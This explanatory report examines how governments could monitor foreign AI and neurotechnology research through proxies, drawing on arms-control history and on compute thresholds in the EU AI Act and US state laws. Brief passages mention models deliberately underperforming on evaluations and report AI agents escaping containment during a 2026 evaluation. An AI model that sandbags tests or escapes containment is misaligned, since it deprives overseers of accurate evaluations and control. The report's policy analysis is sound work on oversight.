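# Monitoring AI and neurotechnology research across borders: feasibility and proxies

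## What a monitor would need to know, and why it cannot look directly

Cross-border monitoring of AI and neurotechnology research is an effort by a government or international body to learn what laboratories in other countries are developing. In AI, the main concern is large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Neurotechnology covers devices and methods that measure, analyse or influence the nervous system, from headbands that record brain waves to electrodes that surgeons place deep in the brain. Both fields promise large benefits, but their products could also do serious harm far outside the country where they were developed. Much of what these laboratories make is software, which is hard to trace and, for modern AI, hard to interpret even when a monitor has the file.

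An inspector checking whether a laboratory abroad was building a dangerous AI model or brain interface would be looking for a dangerous capability, meaning something a system or device can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of it. For example, an AI model might be able to break into computer networks unaided, or a brain interface might be able to infer a person's mental state against their will. The inspector could not see such a capability by looking around the laboratory, and would have to reason from the computers, people and perhaps electrodes there.

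Her work could be monitoring or verification. Monitoring is collecting information about an activity, whether or not any rule forbids it. Verification is establishing whether a party's claim is true or whether it has complied with an agreement. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) uses a definition from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is "complying with its obligations". *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines it more broadly as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, this means attesting to claims about how people develop and use a system: the properties of a training run, the developer's safety tests, the results of evaluations, the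 uses of the finished model, and the amount of computing power. The Board adds that the verifier must do this without compromising the system's security or the developer's proprietary information.

That last condition rules out the obvious method, handing over the files. The definition also assumes that someone has made a claim. If a laboratory has told nobody about a project, and its government has never declared that its list of projects is complete, there is no claim to check, and only monitoring can reveal the project.

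### What goes into an AI model

Every AI model has three components, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Data are the text, images or other material the model learns from. Algorithms are the code that turns the data into a model. Compute is the hardware that performs the calculations, which for the largest models means thousands of AI chips (specialised processors such as the Nvidia H100) in data centres. People still do or direct most of the work behind all three. Training produces a set of model weights, which are numbers adjusted until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

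Of these, only the chips and the people are physical. The data, the algorithms and the weights are files, which makes them portable. A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A ten-gigabit network connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second and would move the whole file in just under eleven minutes. The code that trained the model is far smaller.

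Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so finding a file on a laboratory's server does not show how many other copies exist. An encrypted copy looks like random data to anyone without the key. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for a state to show credibly that nobody has copied a dataset. Weights pose the same problem, and the November 2026 Biometric Update article *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that nobody can recall them once they leave a provider's control. Algorithms are even harder to track because an engineer can remember the central idea of one. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that any control on algorithms would also require controls on personnel.

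Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking claims about models, development practices and chip production. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful, because a state with a secret project decides who learns of it, can choose staff for their loyalty and can threaten those who might speak. They therefore expect whistleblowers to help a monitor in open academic research, but not in military or secret government work. Their doubt seems right for the projects that would worry a monitor most, but it applies less to a commercial laboratory whose employees regularly leave for its competitors.

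Most proposals for monitoring AI begin with computing power because chips are physical objects and there is a finite number of them. But seeing a chip doesn't reveal what it computes. An inspector walking through a data centre would see only its layout, its hardware and the connections between machines. Harack and colleagues count this in favour of inspections, because a state could admit an inspector without much risk to its secrets, but it also limits what the inspector could learn. Identical racks might be training a new model, serving an old one to customers or forecasting the weather. Satellite images also show the rough scale of a data centre but not its use.

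### What goes into a brain interface

A neurotechnology laboratory also holds both objects and files. The objects are sensors, which pick up activity in the nervous system, and stimulators, which change it. Some stay outside the body. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gives the example of electroencephalography (EEG) headbands, which measure the brain's electrical activity and can also influence it, for instance to regulate sleep. Others are implants. Deep brain stimulation, which relieves symptoms of Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, requires an operation and acts on the nervous system more directly and precisely than a headband can.

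The files are recordings and software. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links brain activity to an external device, through an implant or through sensors outside the skull. It depends on neural decoding, which means inferring movements, words, images or mental states from the recorded activity. Without decoding software, a headband produces only wavy lines. The May 2025 draft of UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology, as quoted by The Sociable, accordingly defined the field as "encompassing both hardware and software". Recordings travel as easily as any other data, moving around the globe in milliseconds, according to UNESCO.

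A monitor who looked only for brain sensors would also miss research that infers mental states from other data. UNESCO draws attention to data on eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance, which do not come from neurotechnology but can be used to infer a person's emotions or level of consciousness. A laboratory doing this work might therefore own no equipment that a customs officer would recognise as neurotechnology.

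The two fields meet in the decoder, because modern neural decoding is machine learning. In a typical speech experiment, a participant with an implant tries to say sentences that appear on a screen, while electrodes record activity in the parts of the brain that control speech. The researchers then train a neural network on the pairs of recordings and sentences, adjusting its weights until it can predict the intended sounds or words from the recording alone. Often a language model then picks the most plausible sentence from the candidates. The training produces a file of weights, which is as easy to copy as those of any other AI model. A copy may be less useful, though, because brains and electrode positions differ, and researchers usually have to recalibrate a decoder before it works well for a new person.

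### Existence, scale, capability and purpose

A monitor might want to know whether a foreign project exists, how large it is, what its product can do, and what it is for. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next.

Existence is the easiest thing to establish for a declared project, since the laboratory can simply show it. Undeclared projects are harder to rule out. Harack and colleagues note that a state can fully account for one team's work but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews the record of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. They repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, even though the IAEA was looking for uranium, plutonium and industrial plant, which are much bulkier than a file.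 The failures did less harm than they might have, because other sources of information or the states' own changes of mind led to the end of the weapon programmes in question before any of them produced a weapon.

A monitor can gauge scale, sometimes from a distance, by counting or estimating chips, electricity, staff, or the number of people who have received an implant. She cannot infer the other answers from these quantities. A very large data centre may just host a video service, and a small clinical study may produce a remarkable decoder.

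The monitor cares most about capability. A state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and a suspicious observer can always ask for more.

A technology's purpose may depend entirely on who uses it. UNESCO notes that automatic fatigue monitoring could make truck driving safer, and also that employers might use neurotechnology to watch their staff's cognitive states. Both uses could involve the same headset and decoder. An AI model that finds software flaws can likewise help a defender repair them or an attacker break in. To learn the purpose, a monitor needs evidence about the users, such as contracts, customers or orders, which a closer look at the technology will not provide.

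### Why reading the code would not settle the matter

If a government gave inspectors the training code, the weights and unlimited time, they could learn from the code how the model was meant to learn, including the size of the neural network and the rule for adjusting its weights. They could not learn from the code what the model had actually learned, because that also depends on the data. The same code could train a harmless model on one dataset and a dangerous one on another. The weights of the model in the earlier example are 400 billion unlabelled numbers, and no single number represents the ability to break into a computer network.

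Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that machine learning creates software that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher. Four years later the UN Scientific Advisory Board still judged that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, "even by their own developers". Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model, but the Board considered its techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. The Board's examples of what a verifier could establish now or soon covered the amount, allocation and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety protocols, but not a direct reading of what a model can do.

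The inspectors would have to run the model and test it, as developers do. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties with this, which are confirming that the model under test is the right one, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making sure the test is good. They warn that the science of evaluations is still at an early stage, so a verifier may miss important properties even if engineers solve the first two problems. A good score is fairly strong evidence that a capability exists, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it does not, since the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the developer may have built the model to underperform. Harack and colleagues treat deliberate underperformance as a real possibility and are unsure whether automated checks of the code could catch it.

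What a model can do also depends on what it is connected to, so two laboratories with identical weights could have quite different capabilities. During an evaluation in July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though OpenAI had the weights, the code and control of the test. Biometric Update concludes that the risk of an autonomous system depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model.

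Brain interfaces pose a similar problem. An inspector could not tell from a decoder's weights how accurately it would work on a new person, or on someone trying to resist it. Someone would have to test it on people to find out.

### The absence of a right to inspect

Inspectors would also need a right of access, and at present no international body has the right to inspect laboratories in either field. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025, has 40 experts who assess evidence and publish reports, but it sets no rules and enforces no standards (The Next Web, 2026). More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), but the agency does not exist. In November 2026 several governments and AI companies signed a France-led declaration that promises more information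 sharing and early warning of serious incidents. The declaration is voluntary, and for that reason experts cited in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* doubted that it would work. UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is not legally binding either, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

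Some binding duties exist, for example under the EU AI Act and Californian law, but none gives international inspectors a right of entry. Governments themselves may know less than a foreign monitor would expect. The United States and China appear to have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 commentary by Lee and Hedlin, argues that the leading companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the channel would need, and that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government.

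Without an agreement or a right of entry, an international body can verify a laboratory's claims only if the laboratory or its government cooperates. Elsewhere it can only monitor, mostly through proxies. A proxy is something observable that serves as evidence of a capability nobody can observe directly. Examples include the number of AI chips a company has bought and a hospital's permit to implant an experimental electrode. An accurate chip count measures the scale of a company's hardware, but its value as evidence of capability depends on how closely the two are correlated. The strength of that correlation varies between proxies and can change as the technology does.

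## When indirect monitoring can work

States have long had to judge each other by indirect evidence, because rivals rarely let each other inspect their weapons factories. Political scientists have used this history to work out when monitoring can support an arms-control agreement. Much of what they found also applies to laboratories, since a government deciding whether to admit inspectors must consider what else those inspectors will learn.

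### Why an honest state might refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the fear of cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare. Inspectors could detect cheating, but states seldom let them in because inspections also expose military secrets. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns things that would help an enemy attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

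They formalise the problem with two states, one of which may arm in secret while the other monitors it. If both keep to a deal, they share a surplus, because neither has to pay for an arms race or a war. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, a deal deters cheating when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the monitor notices a programme that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the surplus a cheater loses if exposed, $G$ is what it would gain from the new weapon, and $k$ is the cost of the programme. $\lambda$ also appears on the left because, in the model, a successful programme always becomes known.

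Suppose that $S$ is 10, $G$ is 40, $k$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The temptation on the right-hand side is then 7, and the monitor needs at least a 63% chance of noticing the programme. If $\lambda$, the chance of quick success, rises to 0.25, the monitor needs at least an 87% chance. A small increase in the speed of development can therefore require much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. In the example, if the monitored state can safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance of detection, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides. The monitoring state could then reach the required 63% only by using its own satellites and spies, which don't need anyone's permission.

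Iraq shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam's life while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Refusal of access is therefore a poor proxy for guilt, at least where a government has other reasons to keep people out.

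The outcome was better for the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept their own proposal. They later devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments came to see the risk to their secrets as mild, though the Americans understood that the scheme could miss some violations.

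### Missile silos and fermenters

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military or forbidden uses from permitted ones. It depends on whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether states develop and deploy it differently, and how long it takes to convert a civilian version. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in civilian industry and in other activities a state wants to protect. It tends to be high when a technology is cheap and has many uses.

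If distinguishability is low, a monitor has to look closely, and if integration is high, looking closely exposes a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail for technologies with both problems, which they place in a "dead zone". They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some by period because the technology had changed.

Long-range missiles became easier to monitor as they became more distinct from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch facilities for nuclear missiles and space flights. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the nuclear missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites with a lot of equipment around them. The United States stopped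 demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits that each could check with its own satellites.

Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for this success, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets had become easier to tell apart, citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate that focused on physical differences between them. Both changes probably mattered, since better satellite cameras help only if the rockets look different. Someone monitoring laboratories could likewise gain or lose a good proxy because the technology changed, even if the monitoring instruments stayed the same.

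A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, is a much harder case. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national-security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) points out that the same fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A monitor outside the building would see little difference. Inside, she might have to examine the microbes and the production process, which could be among the company's most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone.

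This helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectorate. Its members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley thinks the technology made agreement harder, but he also blames disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

A comparison with chemical weapons supports the view that politics is a large part of the obstacle to monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same two scores as modern biotechnology, because both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the military uses are hard to distinguish from the civilian. Yet the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system, which the chemical industry helped to shape by pressing for limits that protected its trade secrets. Negotiators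 can use the two scores to anticipate where monitoring will be difficult, but not to predict whether states will accept it.

### Where AI clusters and brain interfaces belong

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. They are referring to military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code, and the researchers' dataset excludes components such as microprocessors. Harack and colleagues also see the transparency-security trade-off as a difficulty in verifying AI agreements, but they think verification may be workable. The two groups disagree partly because they expect monitors to inspect different things.

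A training cluster, the linked AI chips that train a model, is easier to observe than an AI system's code. Daley places clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because they are large physical installations, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria, only size makes a cluster distinguishable. Military and civilian developers can use the same chips in similar buildings, and an operator can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software. Small collections of chips are common and mostly harmless. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the European think tank CFG, mentions several American universities that had announced holdings of 100 to 300 H100 chips for research. It adds that a networking technology common in AI clusters also moves data in ordinary business databases. Integration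 is therefore high, and it will probably rise as more of the economy comes to depend on AI.

Where clusters fall also depends on the rule. A ban on training for military purposes would put them in the dead zone. An agreement could instead require states to declare every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. Violations would then be easier to distinguish because they would have to be large, although a monitor would still need to tell a large training run from other large jobs. Disclosure would become the main obstacle, since inspectors could still learn a good deal about a country's industry and armed forces. States have managed that obstacle for warships and aircraft by relying on their own intelligence or strictly limiting inspections.

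Vaynman and Volpe do not score brain-computer interfaces, but their criteria suggest that implants and headsets would score differently. Research on an implant that restores speech could use the same electrodes, recordings and decoding methods as research on extracting information from an unwilling person. Distinguishability is therefore low, even if having to recalibrate a decoder for each new person somewhat slows conversion from one use to the other. Integration is also low, because implants require surgery and have few uses so far.

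This combination resembles nuclear technology, which Vaynman and Volpe score as hard to distinguish but confined to a few uses. States accepted intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear plants partly because the inspectors would learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials worried about industrial espionage in nuclear technology but raised no security risks beyond it. An inspector in a hospital's implant programme would similarly learn little about the country's army or the rest of its economy, though she might see patients' records and a company's designs. A military laboratory would have more to protect.

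Headsets are cheaper and do not require surgery. If employers, carmakers and games companies adopt them widely, integration will rise and headsets will move towards the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe found that satellites moved in this direction. Before 1970, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could identify their purposes fairly well. Later, the same spacecraft could repair or sabotage a satellite, and much of the economy depended on satellites.

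The table compares these cases. The entries for missiles, nuclear plants and biotechnology follow Vaynman and Volpe's scores. The entries for AI and neurotechnology, which they did not score, apply the same criteria.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Main obstacle to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | High | Low | Little from the technology itself |
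| Nuclear material production | Low | Low | Detection |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | Low | High in industry, low in armed forces | Detection and disclosure |
| AI clusters, under a rule about purpose | Low | High | Detection and disclosure |
| AI clusters, under a rule about size | Medium | High | Mainly disclosure |
| Implanted brain interfaces | Low | Low | Mainly detection |
| Consumer headsets | Low | Rising | Detection, with disclosure growing |

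### Three inspections or seven

Indirect monitoring leaves some doubt even when a technology is well suited to it, and someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley's example is the negotiation in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

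A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections might have mattered. If instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test with three visits and a 55% chance with seven. A government might consider 28% enough to deter a cautious opponent, or it might consider even 55% too low because it feared undetected tests. Seismologists could improve the estimates, but governments would still have to decide what chance of detection was enough.

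According to Daley, both numbers of inspections, three and seven, were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and each extra visit was another opportunity for espionage. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including inspection procedures, and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive verification.

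Opponents of an agreement can also use real technical doubts to raise the standard for verification. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes the argument over whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of the test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a state caught cheating. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where an opponent could present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

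### Deciding how much to detect, and how soon

Mittelsteadt borrows a test for verification from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary. Verification is good enough if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Applying the test requires judging how much cheating is significant and how long a response would take. Nuclear safeguards limit disagreement over these judgements by fixing some numbers in advance.

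The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets timeliness goals for detecting a diversion, which reflect how long it would take to turn each material into weapon parts. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

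Inspectors can use these figures to decide how accurately to measure and how often to visit, but the figures do not guarantee that they can meet the goals. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it with an error of 1%, the error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors would also need cameras, seals and other evidence. The figures also depend on inspectors knowing where to look. Baker describes undeclared plants that the IAEA missed, and these were outside its accounts.

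An AI agreement would need similar numbers. Daley asks how large an undeclared training run a monitor must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. Choosing the size would be harder than it was for plutonium, because better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability, while a bomb still needs several kilograms of fissile material. A compute threshold would need regular revision to keep corresponding to the same capability.

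It is unclear what unit a monitor should count in neurotechnology. Electrodes and implanted patients would be easy to count, but neither number shows when a decoder becomes dangerous. An agreement might have to forbid a use, such as decoding without consent, and the monitor would again have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

### Better tools can expose more secrets

Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that whether better monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on the tool. A satellite helps because it works from outside a country's borders, needs no access, and can photograph the same things with or without an agreement. A tool that needs the other side's cooperation helps only if the monitor can show that it controls what the tool collects. To show this, the monitor may have to reveal how the tool works, which it may want to keep secret.

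Daley takes the argument further for AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a threshold and allow it to be monitored. Laboratories would supply records of chip use. Each record looks harmless, but a long series might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. AI tools make such inferences easier, especially when an analyst can combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications. The monitored state also has to consider what analysts with better tools might learn from the same stored records years later.

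Daley fears the result is a loop in which a state that worries about these inferences restricts its data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which makes the worry about espionage worse.

His remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not see would not be enough. The missile-factory sensor of the 1980s achieved something close to this separation, and cryptographic methods might do the same for computing records.

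Daley admits he can only guess whether this would work against a determined state. The research he cites reduced leakage in six verification tasks, each much narrower than a whole inspection system. A filter also can't limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

A filter that passes on only the answer to an agreed question also removes clues to violations that nobody thought to ask about. Such clues mattered in Iraq, where, according to Coe and Vaynman, parts of the nuclear programme and most of the biological programme stayed hidden after the Gulf War and came to light only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. A filter also cannot help when the compliance information is itself secret. Vaynman gives the example of an agreement to keep a weapon away from military bases. A state would have to reveal where its bases are, which would give an enemy a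 list of targets. A full inventory of a country's AI chips might be similarly sensitive.

The loop may be weaker than Daley suggests. He gives no example of better analysis causing an agreement to fail, whereas satellites made missile limits possible and a well-designed sensor helped the 1987 treaty. His argument is stronger for detailed records that a laboratory hands over continuously than for evidence that a monitor can gather from outside. This favours starting with outside evidence and asking for records only where that evidence leaves a specific doubt.

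### What makes a good proxy

Whether outside evidence is enough depends on the proxies available, which a monitor can compare on six criteria.

Indirect monitoring depends most on how closely the proxy is tied to the capability. Plutonium is closely tied to nuclear weapons because a bomb needs plutonium or another fissile material. Training compute is less closely tied to what an AI model can do. Daley notes, for instance, that some models gain new abilities by using more compute to answer a question, without further training.

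Coverage is the share of violators that the proxy would reveal. A register of licensed laboratories can be accurate but still have poor coverage if violators never apply for a licence. False alarms are compliant sites that the proxy flags. A monitor who lowers the threshold for raising an alarm usually catches more violators but also flags more compliant sites.

A proxy should also provide evidence early enough to act on. Battleships took years to build, which is one reason the naval powers between the world wars could rely on spies and newspapers. For AI, the time may be much shorter. Once a model exists, someone can copy its weights, so in Daley's view a monitor who learns of a training run only afterwards has had no warning.

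A proxy is harder to manipulate when changing it forces a violator to give up some of the capability it is trying to hide. Vaynman and Volpe observe that a navy could once make a metal warship look like a merchant ship, but only with changes that made it a worse warship. The title of a research project is a weaker proxy because a violator can change it without affecting the research.

Intrusiveness is how much the monitor learns beyond what it needs to check. Agreements vary widely in how intrusive they are, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) treats the intensity of verification as something to measure, starting from features such as the number of inspection mechanisms. A site visit usually has a stronger link to the capability than a satellite image does, but it is far more intrusive. No proxy is likely to do well on all six criteria, so a monitor will probably want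 to combine several.

### How many alarms are real

When violations are rare, even a proxy with high coverage and a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 sites, of which 5 break the rule, using a proxy that flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 violators and about 50 of the 995 compliant sites, so only about 8% of the alarms will be real.

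The result depends heavily on how common violations are. If 50 of the 1,000 sites broke the rule, almost half of the same proxy's alarms would be correct. A monitor therefore cannot interpret an alarm without estimating how many violators to expect, and for secret research that estimate may be little more than a guess.

A monitor could require two proxies to agree before raising an alarm. If the proxies are independent and each flags 90% of violators and 5% of compliant sites, both will flag 81% of violators and 0.25% of compliant sites. About 62% of alarms are then real, but the monitor misses 19% of violators instead of the 10% missed with one proxy. If the monitor raises an alarm when either proxy flags a site, it catches 99% of violators, but 95% of its alarms are false.

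| When the monitor raises an alarm | Violators flagged, of 5 | Compliant sites flagged, of 995 | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy flags the site | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| Either of two independent proxies does | 4.95 | 97.0 | 5% |
| Both of two independent proxies do | 4.05 | 2.5 | 62% |
| Both do, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.05 | 24.9 | 14% |

Two proxies are independent here if, among compliant sites, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same holds for detections among violators. Real proxies are often not independent because they have a common cause. An innocent data centre that hosts videos would have both high electricity use and a large cooling system, so the two should not count as separate pieces of evidence for a secret training run. If the second proxy repeats half of the first one's false alarms,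 as in the last row of the table, the share of alarms that are real falls from 62% to 14%. Violators can also make proxies dependent, since an organisation that hides one signal will probably try to hide the other. The monitor should therefore look for proxies with different innocent explanations, such as electricity use and hiring, even if each is slightly less accurate.

Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that complied may still be punished, but they leave false alarms out of their main model. Each mistaken visit also exposes an innocent laboratory's secrets.

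False alarms also use up inspections. Suppose the monitor may make seven visits a year, the number the United States wanted in 1963, and a visit always reveals whether there is a violation. With one proxy, she has about 54 alarms and will find on average 0.6 violators. With two independent proxies, she has six or seven alarms, can visit nearly all of them, and will find about four of the five violators. If the proxies share half their false alarms, she will find about one.

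## Training compute as a measure of capability

Lawmakers already use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for dangerous AI. The EU and two US states have attached legal duties to models that exceed a set amount. A monitor can estimate training compute early, and a developer cannot easily reduce it without losing some capability. However, training compute has tracked capability less closely since 2024, and a limit fixed in a treaty would become a less accurate measure every year.

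Training compute is measured as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one A100 performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week.

### Counting the operations

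An investigator who knows which chips a developer used, for how long and how busy they were can multiply these together. Someone who knows the model can instead work from its size and its training data. For a dense language model, which uses all its weights on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (the weights), and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

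Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training compute was about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

"Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and it was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Counting the 37 billion gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, while counting all 671 billion gives $6 \times 10^{25}$. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ lies between the two, so a monitor who knew only the model's file size, which reflects all its parameters, could wrongly conclude that it exceeds the threshold.

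*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, discusses checking a developer's declared training compute by comparing the results of the two methods. The hardware method is less intrusive because a company that rents out chips can report how much a customer used them without seeing the customer's code or data.

### Why compute came to stand for capability

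Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks.

Meta provided something close to an experiment in 2024, when it released eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They came out within eight months, so better algorithms can explain little of the difference between them. The commentator tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.)

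Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Developers plan large runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. On the paper's fairly optimistic assumptions about chip prices, a final training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about 7 million dollars and one of $10^{26}$ about 70 million. Lowering training compute makes a model worse if the algorithms stay the same, whereas a developer that wanted to stay below a limit on benchmark scores might be able to lower a score without making the model much less useful.

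Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk, which is what a monitor cares about. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the risk from a given capability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can respond. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, and nothing else linked compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

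### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets the lower of the two compute thresholds now in law. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and only one of the criteria listed for doing so concerns compute, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025).

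The figure of $10^{26}$ FLOP first appeared in a US executive order of October 2023, which has since been revoked. California and New York later used the same figure in state laws.

| Instrument | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | In force | Notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
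| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | $10^{26}$ operations | In force | Publishing a transparency report and reporting critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 | For large developers, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | $10^{26}$ operations | Revoked | Telling the federal government about planned training, security measures and safety tests |

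These domestic rules matter here because an international agreement would probably borrow their method, and because they have already run into its problems.

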